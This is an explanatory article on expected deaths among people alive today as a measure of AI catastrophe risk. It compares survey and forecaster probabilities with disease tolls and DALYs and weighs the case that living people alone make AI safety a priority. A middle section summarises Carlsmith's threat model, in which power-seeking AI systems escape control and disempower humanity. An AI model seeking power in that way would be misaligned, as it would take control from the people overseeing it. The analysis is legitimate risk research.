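# Expected deaths among people alive today as a measure of AI risk

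## What an expected-death estimate multiplies

An event's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Risk analysts use this figure to measure the danger of reactor accidents, dam failures and asteroid impacts, and some writers now use it for artificial intelligence (AI). They take a probability that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe, most often because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. They then multiply it by the number of people alive today, about 8.2 billion, leaving out people not yet born.

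Written out, the calculation has three factors:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × share of people killed × people alive

If the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 5%, the expected deaths are 0.05 × 1.00 × 8.2 billion = 410 million. There is a 95% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen and a 5% chance that it kills 8.2 billion people. The 410 million is the average of the deaths in those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and not a prediction of how many people will die.

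The result is proportional to each factor. If the share killed is 100%, which happens only in extinction, each percentage point of probability adds 82 million expected deaths. A 10% probability then gives 820 million, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 8.2 million. Because the world's population is so large, a probability that most people would call small still gives a number on the scale of a world war.

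The formula doesn't account for when the deaths would happen. A 5% chance spread over a century and a 5% chance within ten years both give 410 million expected deaths, so anyone comparing AI with a disease first has to convert the total into a yearly average.

### Where the method comes from

The calculation was first used to study global catastrophes in work on asteroids. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published *Impacts on the Earth by Asteroids and Comets* in the journal Nature. They could not estimate the risk from death records, because no large impact has killed a population in recorded history. Instead, they used craters and telescope counts to estimate how often objects of each size strike the Earth, and models of dust, darkness and failed harvests to estimate roughly how many people would die. In their central case, an object about 1.5 kilometres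 wide or larger strikes once in 500,000 years and kills about 1.5 billion people, which averages 3,000 deaths a year. They put an American's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, the same as their figure for a passenger plane crash, even though most of the impact risk comes from an event that almost certainly will not happen in any reader's lifetime.

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals court judge, extended the approach to man-made dangers in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), measuring losses in money instead of deaths. One of his examples was a particle accelerator that might, under an unlikely hypothesis, destroy the planet. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of this each year and put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very low. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of $60 million a year, which can be compared with the value of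 the experiments.

Chapman and Morrison could estimate a frequency from a physical record, but Posner had to assume one, and so must anyone who calculates expected deaths from AI.

### The probabilities that go in

For AI, then, the first factor is somebody's judgement. Three sets of judgements turn up again and again.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, but so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a world whose people have permanently lost all say over their future. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) points out that Ord's numbers include only events from which humanity never recovers, and that he thinks events that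 kill billions may be much more likely. He gives nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

Ord starts from a roughly even chance that someone will build AI this century that can outperform people at almost every task, so his 10% implies about a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. He also assumes that people will make a serious effort to reduce existential risks, and thinks the total risk from all causes would be about twice as high if they did not. The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that the numbers serve to "show the right order of magnitude". Readers often drop these qualifications. A question on an online forum, *Why is Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, describes the 10% as the chance of "humanity to die this century", which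 is more than Ord claims. Multiplying his 10% by 8.2 billion also treats existential catastrophe as the death of everyone.

The second set comes from polls of AI researchers. According to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which runs the polls, there have been four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the third, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading venues. Not all of them saw every question. The relevant question, reprinted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), concerns the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

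AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the same question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. The survey had a response rate of about 10% from nearly 20,000 invitations, and the researchers who ran it think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. They also warn that even experts may be wrong about an unprecedented risk.

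Anyone who wants a single number from a poll like this must choose between the median and the mean. If everyone dies, the 2023 median gives 410 million expected deaths, and the mean of the same answers gives 1.3 billion. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, while the median is the middle researcher's answer.

The event in the question also covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction, permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment, and counts any one of them as a permanent catastrophe. A researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, which could in principle happen with few deaths.

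The third set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants forecast extinction itself, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If such an extinction kills everyone, these probabilities imply 246 million and 31 million expected deaths.

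The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a much lower bar than extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

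| Who estimated | When | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers polled by AI Impacts, as Kauk reports | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers polled by AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 (published September 2026) | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
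| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow AI progress) or 10% (rapid) |

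The three 10% figures in the table refer to different events. The panel's event could kill as little as a tenth of humanity, so a 10% probability of it implies at least 82 million expected deaths, compared with 820 million for a 10% probability of extinction.

Estimates also cover different periods, which can change the probability considerably. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert put the probability of the catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Some people in the industry use much shorter periods. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

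### Why count only people now alive

Many of the philosophers who worry most about human extinction do so chiefly because of the people who would never exist. Derek Parfit gave the standard illustration in 1984, comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history. An expected-death count restricted to people alive today produces the same ranking as most people's. With today's population, the first war kills about 8.1 billion people and the second kills 82 million more, and the count gives every death equal weight.

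Parfit's judgement is close to the central claim of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority. A writer can have several reasons not to rely on it.

The most principled basis for counting only people alive today is a person-affecting view, which values how existing people fare and places little or no value on adding happy people to the world. On this view, curing a child of malaria is good, while bringing one more happy child into being is roughly neutral. Extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the billions of later lives that never begin add little or nothing to the loss. The view has odd consequences. If everyone alive became painlessly infertile and lived out a full life, humanity would end without any early deaths, and an expected-death count would be zero.

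Other people leave future generations out because they do not trust the numbers. They may believe that a person born in the year 5000 matters as much as anyone today, but doubt that anybody knows how many such people there will be or whether a grant made this year helps them. Estimates of the future population differ by many powers of ten, so if the formula includes one, the result depends mostly on which estimate is used and much less on everything else, including the probability under discussion.

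The last reason is tactical. A health minister or a voter may have no opinion on whether it is good to create happy people, but almost everyone accepts that the death of 8.2 billion living people would be very bad. If that premise is enough to make AI safety a priority, the argument doesn't need population ethics. A longtermist can make the same argument and treat the figure as a lower bound on the loss, provided that future lives would be worth living. For someone with a person-affecting view, the figure is close to the whole loss.

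Ord is a longtermist, but in *The Precipice* he includes the present among five moral foundations for concern about existential risk, because a catastrophe would be a disaster for the people it struck. The other four are the future, the past (what living people owe to earlier generations), the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's possible significance in the cosmos.

### The size of a problem and the good of an extra dollar

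Even a perfectly accurate count of expected deaths would measure only the size of a problem. A donor or a finance ministry has to know how much the next dollar would change the probability of catastrophe.

Two dangers can each carry 410 million expected deaths but differ in tractability, which is how much of a problem a given amount of extra money or work removes. For example, another $1 billion of work on the first might lower its probability from 5% to 4.99%, preventing 820,000 expected deaths. The same $1 billion would change nothing about the second if nobody had any idea what to do about it.

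Neglectedness, meaning how little money and work a problem already receives, affects how much good an extra dollar does because the first people to work on a problem usually make the easiest gains. Suppose each doubling of spending removes the same share of a problem. Then an extra dollar does ten times as much good on a problem that receives $100 million a year as on an otherwise identical problem that receives $1 billion. This is only a rule of thumb. A field may be small because nothing in it works, and some problems show no progress until spending passes a threshold.

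Asteroids are again a convenient case, because the work on them has mostly succeeded. Three thousand expected deaths a year is small compared with the toll of any major disease. But telescopes are cheap, and astronomers have now found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, none of which is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. That search removed most of the expected deaths that Chapman and Morrison had counted, so the next telescope can remove far fewer.

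AI has no comparable catalogue to complete, and there is no agreed figure for how much a given sum of money would lower the probability. Gregory Lewis made an early attempt at such a figure in 2018, for existential risk in general and counting only people already alive.

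## Expected AI deaths beside the yearly toll of disease

Expected AI deaths in the hundreds of millions are easier to judge beside a familiar figure, such as deaths from disease. But epidemiologists count disease deaths per year, while the AI figure is a total. In 2022 a teacher of introductory courses on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, described a quick way to make the two comparable, which is to ask students how many people AI would kill in an average year. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 100 years averages out to about 1 person in 1,000 each year. In a population of seven billion, that is 7 million deaths a year, roughly 17 times the toll of malaria. A 1% risk averages 700,000 deaths a year and a 0.1% risk averages 70,000.

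With today's 8.2 billion people, the three averages become 8.2 million, 820,000 and 82,000. The malaria figure needs updating too. A ratio of 17 implies about 410,000 malaria deaths a year, which is what the World Health Organization (WHO) first estimated for 2019. The WHO has since changed its method, and its estimates have gone up. Its *World malaria report 2025* estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, slightly more than in 2023 (UN News, 2025). So a 10% AI risk now averages about 13 times as many deaths a year as malaria, instead of 17.

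The conversion is a single division:

average deaths a year = probability × people killed ÷ years the probability covers

Dividing a 10% risk over a century by 100 gives 0.1% a year, which is slightly too low. If an event can happen only once and has the same chance every year, the yearly chance must be 0.105% to reach 10% over the century. That error of about 5% is tiny compared with the disagreement over the probability itself.

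### Deaths from disease and the break-even probability

Most of the disease figures here come from the Global Burden of Disease study, based at the University of Washington. It began in 1991 with 106 conditions (Bhutta 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*) and now covers 375 diseases and injuries. The study estimates that 60.1 million people died from all causes in 2023. UN demographers put the yearly total slightly higher, at about 62 million.

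Cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, killed 19.2 million people in 2023 by the study's estimate. Cancer killed 10.4 million, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. The WHO estimated 1.23 million deaths from tuberculosis in 2024, and the UN programme UNAIDS estimated 630,000 from HIV. Measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026).

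The table below ranks these causes together with four levels of AI risk. The AI rows assume the risk covers 100 years and the catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people. The last two columns give the probability at which such a catastrophe would cause the same average number of deaths a year, if the risk covers 100 years and 20 years respectively.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Matching AI risk over 100 years | Matching AI risk over 20 years |
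|---|---|---|---|
| All causes (2023) | 60.1 million | 73% | 15% |
| Cardiovascular disease (2023) | 19.2 million | 23% | 4.7% |
| Cancer (2023) | 10.4 million | 13% | 2.5% |
| **AI, 10% risk** | 8.2 million | 10% | 2% |
| **AI, 5% risk** | 4.1 million | 5% | 1% |
| Tuberculosis (2024) | 1.23 million | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| **AI, 1% risk** | 820,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| HIV (2024) | 630,000 | 0.77% | 0.15% |
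| Malaria (2024) | 610,000 | 0.74% | 0.15% |
| **AI, 0.1% risk** | 82,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Measles (2025) | 72,000 | 0.09% | 0.02% |

The matching risk is a break-even probability. To find it, set the yearly average for AI equal to the yearly deaths from the disease and solve for the probability:

break-even probability = yearly deaths × years ÷ people alive

For malaria over a century, this is 610,000 × 100 ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.74%. If the chance of AI killing everyone this century is higher than that, AI carries more expected deaths than malaria. The comparison is useful because it doesn't require a precise estimate. Someone who puts the risk between 2% and 20% can conclude that AI carries more expected deaths than malaria, HIV or tuberculosis, but not whether it carries more than cancer.

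The break-even for all causes together is about 75%. It is below 100% because at today's rate about 6 billion people would die in a century, fewer than are alive now. The number of deaths a year will rise as the world's young population ages.

Whether AI ranks above or below malaria depends on which group's estimate from the previous section one uses. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% by 2100, which averages 400,000 deaths a year over 78 years, about two thirds of the malaria toll. The domain experts in the same tournament gave 3%, which averages 3.2 million deaths a year, well above tuberculosis and well below cancer.

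Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at the other end. It averages more than 82 million expected deaths a year, which is more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. The polls of AI researchers can't go into the table without an assumed time period, because the question had no deadline. If a median answer of 10% is read as the chance that everyone dies, it works out to 8.2 million expected deaths a year over a century, or 41 million a year over 20 years.

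The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a lower threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so its forecasts give only minimum death tolls. Its 10% forecast for rapid AI progress implies at least 1.1 million expected deaths a year until 2100, and its 2% forecast for slow progress implies at least 220,000.

### Keeping totals and yearly rates apart

Expected deaths from AI and deaths from a disease should be compared over the same period. A 10% risk gives 820 million expected deaths over a century. Malaria kills 610,000 people a year, or 61 million over a century at the present rate, so the AI figure is about 13 times as large. Comparing average deaths per year gives the same ratio. An easy mistake is to divide the 820 million by malaria's yearly toll, which makes AI look more than 1,300 times as bad as malaria.

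The choice of period still matters. Suppose that the whole 10% risk falls within the next 20 years, because by then people will either have learned to control advanced AI or have failed to. The expected total is still 820 million deaths, but the yearly average is five times as high, at 41 million. Malaria would kill only 12 million people in that time, so the ratio of expected AI deaths to malaria deaths rises from 13 to 67. Both ratios are correct, but a donor planning for the next two decades would use 67, while someone comparing tolls over the whole century would use 13, since the AI risk in this example drops to zero after year 20 and malaria continues to kill.

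The break-even figures assume that each disease keeps killing at its present rate, which is a poor forecast for many of them. Measles deaths fell by 91% between 2000 and 2025, Africanews reports. If malaria deaths halved every 25 years, the century's total would be about 21 million instead of 61 million, and an AI risk of 0.25% would match it. Cancer deaths, however, rose by 49% between 2000 and 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, mostly because there are more people and they are older. At any given age, people are now less likely to die of cancer.

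The two totals also count different people. The AI figure includes only people alive today, whereas most of the people malaria would kill over the next hundred years are children who have not been born yet. Someone who excludes future people from the AI estimate on principle should presumably exclude them from the malaria total too, which would make it much smaller. The AI total would also be smaller for a catastrophe late in the century, because many people alive today will have died of something else by then. Comparing yearly rates avoids some of this trouble by treating both dangers as if they struck a population like today's, a simplification that works best for short periods.

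A yearly average also doesn't show how deaths are spread over time. COVID-19 killed 18.0 million people between 2020 and 2023, including 9.4 million in 2021, which is more than the yearly average of 8.2 million for a 10% AI risk. Yet if a pandemic of that size came once a century, it would average 180,000 deaths a year, less than a third of malaria's toll. Most governments would not rank such a pandemic below malaria. An AI catastrophe is a more extreme case, because there is no possible future in which AI kills 8.2 million people every year for a century. One of the main disputes about using expected deaths to rank causes is whether an all-or-nothing loss should count the same as a steady one with the same average.

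### Counting years of life

A count of deaths gives equal weight to a two-year-old and a ninety-year-old, but diseases kill people at very different ages. In Burkina Faso, one of the countries with the most malaria, the disease killed about 3,500 people in 2024, more than 2,200 of them under five, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Most people who die of heart disease are old. The average age at death from all causes is 63.4 worldwide, but it ranges from under 22 in Niger to 86 for women in Japan.

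If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, people would lose roughly 40 years of life on average. That is much less than a small child who dies loses, but much more than a typical person who dies of cancer does.

Epidemiologists allow for age with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, describe how the Global Burden of Disease study calculates it, as the sum of two parts:

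DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths at each age multiplied by a standard life expectancy at that age. The standard is high, close to 90 years at birth, and applies in every country, so a newborn's death anywhere adds nearly 90 years to the total.

To calculate years lived with disability, the researchers multiply the number of people who have a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). If 100 people spend a year with a condition weighted at 0.2, they lose 20 healthy years in total. The researchers then adjust for people who have several conditions at once.

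In 2023 the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs, 1.81 billion to early death and 990 million to ill health. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, was the largest single cause, at 193 million. Disorders of newborn babies rank only fifth by death rate but came second in DALYs, at 170 million, because each death takes away almost a whole lifetime. Stroke was third, at 157 million.

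The AI calculation needs one more factor:

average life-years lost a year = probability × people killed × years lost per person ÷ years the probability covers

If each person who died lost 40 years of life, a 10% risk over a century would average 328 million life-years lost per year. The next table repeats the comparison in life-years. The disease figures are for 2023, and the totals for cardiovascular disease and cancer come from the same study.

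| Cause | DALYs a year | Matching AI risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2.80 billion | 85% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 437 million | 13% |
| **AI, 10% risk** | 328 million | 10% |
| Cancer | 271 million | 8.3% |
| Newborn disorders | 170 million | 5.2% |
| **AI, 5% risk** | 164 million | 5% |
| Malaria, least developed countries only | 41.9 million | 1.3% |
| **AI, 1% risk** | 33 million | 1% |
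| **AI, 0.1% risk** | 3.3 million | 0.1% |

Two of the rankings change when the measure is life-years instead of deaths. A 1% AI risk causes more expected deaths than malaria but fewer lost life-years, even though the malaria row covers only about the least developed fifth of countries. A 10% AI risk causes fewer expected deaths than cancer but more lost life-years. Each cancer death takes away about 25 years of life by the study's own standard, compared with 40 for the average victim of an AI catastrophe.

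The 40-year figure estimates how much longer people alive today will actually live, whereas the study's DALY figures credit everyone with the standard life expectancy. By that standard, a person in their early thirties, close to the world average age, loses about 55 years. Using 55 years for AI deaths is more consistent with published DALYs, and it lowers the break-even risk from 1.3% to 0.9% for malaria, from 8.3% to 6% for cancer and from 85% to 62% for all causes. The toll from a 1% AI risk is then almost equal to that of malaria in the least developed countries.

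DALYs also include a lot of nonfatal suffering. Low back pain accounted for 70 million DALYs in 2023, more than malaria in the table. The AI figure consists entirely of early death, because extinction would leave no one living with a disability. A comparison of early deaths alone would use the 1.81 billion years of life lost, which lowers the all-cause break-even to 55% at 40 years per person, or 40% at 55 years.

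None of these disease figures is exact. Hay and colleagues give a 95% uncertainty interval of 17.5 million to 77.3 million for the malaria row. With 40 years per person, the matching AI risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.4%. In his editorial on the study, Bhutta says its accuracy and completeness, among other things, still need to improve. But the answers in the polls of AI researchers vary much more than this fourfold range.

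### What remains after the spending

According to the teacher's example, a 1% AI risk is as important as malaria prevention and much more neglected, while a 0.1% risk deserves fewer resources than likelier dangers. These conclusions don't follow from the yearly averages, because a disease's death toll counts only the deaths that still happen despite everything people already do about it.

According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), wider use of new tools, including better bed nets and vaccines, helped to prevent about 1 million malaria deaths in 2024. If those people had died as well, the toll would have been about 1.6 million and the break-even AI risk 2% per century instead of 0.74%. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) puts the number of malaria deaths averted since 2000 at 14 million. Measles, with 72,000 deaths, is near the bottom of the first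 table because vaccination has saved more than 60 million lives since 2000, so its low toll does not mean that measles vaccines are a low priority.

The toll is also a poor guide to how much more harm could be prevented. Hay and colleagues attribute 45.5% of all DALYs to 88 risk factors that people could in principle change. High blood pressure accounts for the most, followed by fine particles in the air and smoking. They get this share by comparing the actual world with one in which everyone's exposure is at the least harmful level. No health budget could achieve that, and much of the harm from smoking in any year comes from cigarettes that people smoked long before. An extra $1 billion would prevent less, and how much less depends on which programmes are short of money.

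Forecasters don't always say what their AI risk estimates assume about future safety work, whereas malaria's death toll already reflects the use of nets and vaccines. Toby Ord's 10% is similar to malaria's toll in this respect, because it assumes that people will make a serious effort to reduce the danger. If a 5% estimate assumes no further effort, companies and governments may prevent some of the 4.1 million expected deaths a year without a new donor's help. If it assumes a large effort, those deaths may be the hardest to prevent.

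## The case that living people alone make AI safety a top priority

In the early 2020s, effective altruists often introduced AI risk through longtermism. They argued first that people in the distant future matter as much as people today, and then that AI might prevent those future people from existing. Several writers in the movement thought the first step was unnecessary. They argued that an AI catastrophe has at least a few percent chance of happening, that it would probably come within the lifetimes of people now alive and kill them and their families, and that very few people are working to prevent it. In their view, anyone who accepts those claims should treat AI safety as a top priority, whatever they think about future generations.

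### Three versions of the argument

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander concluded that anyone under about 50 has a personal stake in AI risk, because AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He based this on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

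Alexander also thinks that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would fund nearly the same projects, since both expect the main dangers to come before 2100. He had to invent a case where they differ, in which a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. He doubts that donors ever face such a choice.

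The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped coin the word longtermism, replied to Alexander that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thought any agreement between the two camps was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger shrank, people who had joined the field only because of that danger might leave it. MacAskill was talking about recruitment, but the argument itself has the same weakness, because a case based on living people holds only while the risk to them is high.

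In *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argued that most of effective altruism's priorities follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He argued that such small probabilities matter because everyone wants bridges and planes to have far less than a 0.1% chance of failure. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He reasoned that engineers can probably surpass human intelligence, since evolution produced it through a very inefficient search, and that a highly capable system that makes plans and understands power might have an incentive to seek power over people. Nanda doesn't identify as a longtermist, and he gives living people much more weight than people in the distant future.

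Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) is the broadest of the three essays. It argues that extinction would destroy whatever a person values, whether art, knowledge or family, so almost everyone has a reason to reduce the risk. Leech notes that this makes reducing the risk good but not necessarily "the most important thing to do". For that, extinction must also be fairly likely and fairly soon, and people must be able to do something about it.

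Most of Leech's argument depends on the value of future lives. He had planned to exempt people with person-affecting views, but decided that they "probably have to act too" if the chance of extinction in the next 80 years is high enough. He suggested a threshold of 1%, with a question mark. Neither he nor Nanda explained why it should be 1% instead of 0.1% or 5%.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes a similar position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes. He has mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death, but he would still focus on AI risk if far fewer people were at stake, because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected. He is less sure that the case would hold if the risk were very small.

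### A young man's chance of dying from AI

In July 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in the UK applied the argument to himself. He estimated that over the next 30 years he had a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from what he called natural causes. AI made up 41% of the total (3.7 ÷ 9.0).

He used Cotra's probability of AI arriving in each year, and a figure of 7.9% for the danger once it arrives, from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

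| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
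| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six steps gives about 5%. The young man left out the first step because he already had a forecast of when AI would arrive. The other five multiply to 7.9%, and multiplying that by a chance of about 47% that AI arrives by 2052 gives his 3.7%.

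For everything else he used UK life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age from any cause, including accidents and suicides. He estimated that no single cause accounts for more than a quarter of these deaths, or about 1.3 percentage points of the 5.3%. That made AI nearly three times as likely to kill him as any other single cause.

Carlsmith was estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which people might survive, so the 3.7% assumes that losing control of AI means death. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe happens in the year AI arrives, although it might happen much later. On the other hand, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% two months before the young man published. If Carlsmith's 65% for the first step hadn't changed, the 7.9% should have been at least 15%, and the chance of dying from AI about 7%.

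The young man listed several weaknesses in his estimate. Almost everyone who had studied these probabilities in detail was already worried about AI, so the estimates were probably too high. Considering only early death also makes AI seem more important, because over a long enough period the chance of dying from something else approaches 100%, while the AI risk never exceeds 7.9%. He also assumed that medicine would not improve and that AI would be equally dangerous whether it arrived in 2025 or 2050, although he thought an early arrival would be more dangerous. Readers disputed whether such a speculative number should be compared with life table figures.

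His most important correction was to account for other catastrophes, which he had left out. A reader added nuclear war, with a 0.39% chance each year of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a British person would die in it. Over 30 years that comes to about a 5.5% risk of death, more than the total risk in the life table. Including nuclear war reduces AI's share of the total from 41% to roughly a quarter, and including pandemics would reduce it further. The young man agreed. He had been thinking about events that kill everyone, but a war that kills half the population is almost as relevant to any one person.

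He also thought the result probably doesn't make AI safety the most important cause on a person-affecting view. That would depend on how much of the problem people can solve, at what cost, and how many of today's people would still be alive when the catastrophe came. He did expect AI safety to rank first for anyone who valued the long-term future even two to ten times as much as the present.

### The same calculation with forecasts from 2026

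Both forecasts he used are now more than five years old. As a quick replacement, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the three forecasters gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, if only technical limits slow the work. He is not an outlier in the group, since his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

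An automated coder is less capable than the AI in Carlsmith's argument, but a 30-year period starting now leaves two decades after 2035 for the remaining progress. If we treat the 80% as the chance that Carlsmith's kind of AI arrives within 30 years and keep his 7.9%, the chance of dying from AI is 6.3%.

The slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow. This number already accounts for both the chance that AI arrives and the danger it poses, so it replaces both of the young man's inputs. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.8% over 30 years. The panel counted as a catastrophe an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so one person's chance of dying in it is between 0.08% and 0.8%.

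| Forecast | Chance of dying from AI in 30 years | Chance of dying from other causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Fast (2026) | 6.3% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Slow (2026) | 0.08–0.8% | 5.3% | 1.5–13% |

Under the fast forecast, AI is more likely to kill a 23-year-old British man by his early fifties than all the causes of death in the life table combined, while under the slow forecast it may not even be the most likely single cause. The faster arrival of AI explains only part of this difference. The original calculation already gave AI a 47% chance of arriving, so raising that to 100% would only about double the result. Changing the probability that AI is deadly once it exists could affect the result much more. The young man's own guess for that probability was 25%, which under the fast forecast would put his chance of dying from AI at 20%.

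### How little the world spends on it

The claim that few people work on the problem is easier to check. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. They try to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend, or to keep it in check if it doesn't. The guide also estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI.

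If each of those 1,000 people costs $400,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, the field spends about $400 million a year. 80,000 Hours puts overseas aid from all countries at under $200 billion a year. If a fifth of that goes to health, global health receives up to $40 billion, or about 100 times as much as AI safety. The cost per person and the share for health are assumptions, but doubling the first and halving the second would still leave a ratio of 25 to 1. The ratio would be higher if it included what poor countries spend on their own health systems, and lower if it counted work on AI misuse and cybersecurity as AI safety.

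AI safety is neglected compared with global health, even though a 5% risk of AI killing everyone over the next century would average more expected deaths a year than malaria, tuberculosis and HIV cause combined.

### From a large problem to a top priority

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how big, how neglected and how solvable they are. The argument from living people covers size and neglect. Its conclusion also depends on the premise that an extra dollar or year of work would lower the probability of catastrophe enough to do more good than the same dollar or year spent elsewhere.

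In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the AI Futures Project's three authors, observed that Nanda did not calculate how far people could reduce the risk or compare AI with other causes. Carlsmith had explicitly set aside the questions of which interventions are available and how they compare with work on other problems. A reader commenting on *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* similarly objected that showing a risk to be important leaves out much of the case for working on it, and Nanda called the criticism fair. He had already written that a reasonable person could accept his argument and still think that global poverty, climate change or factory farming was a bigger problem.

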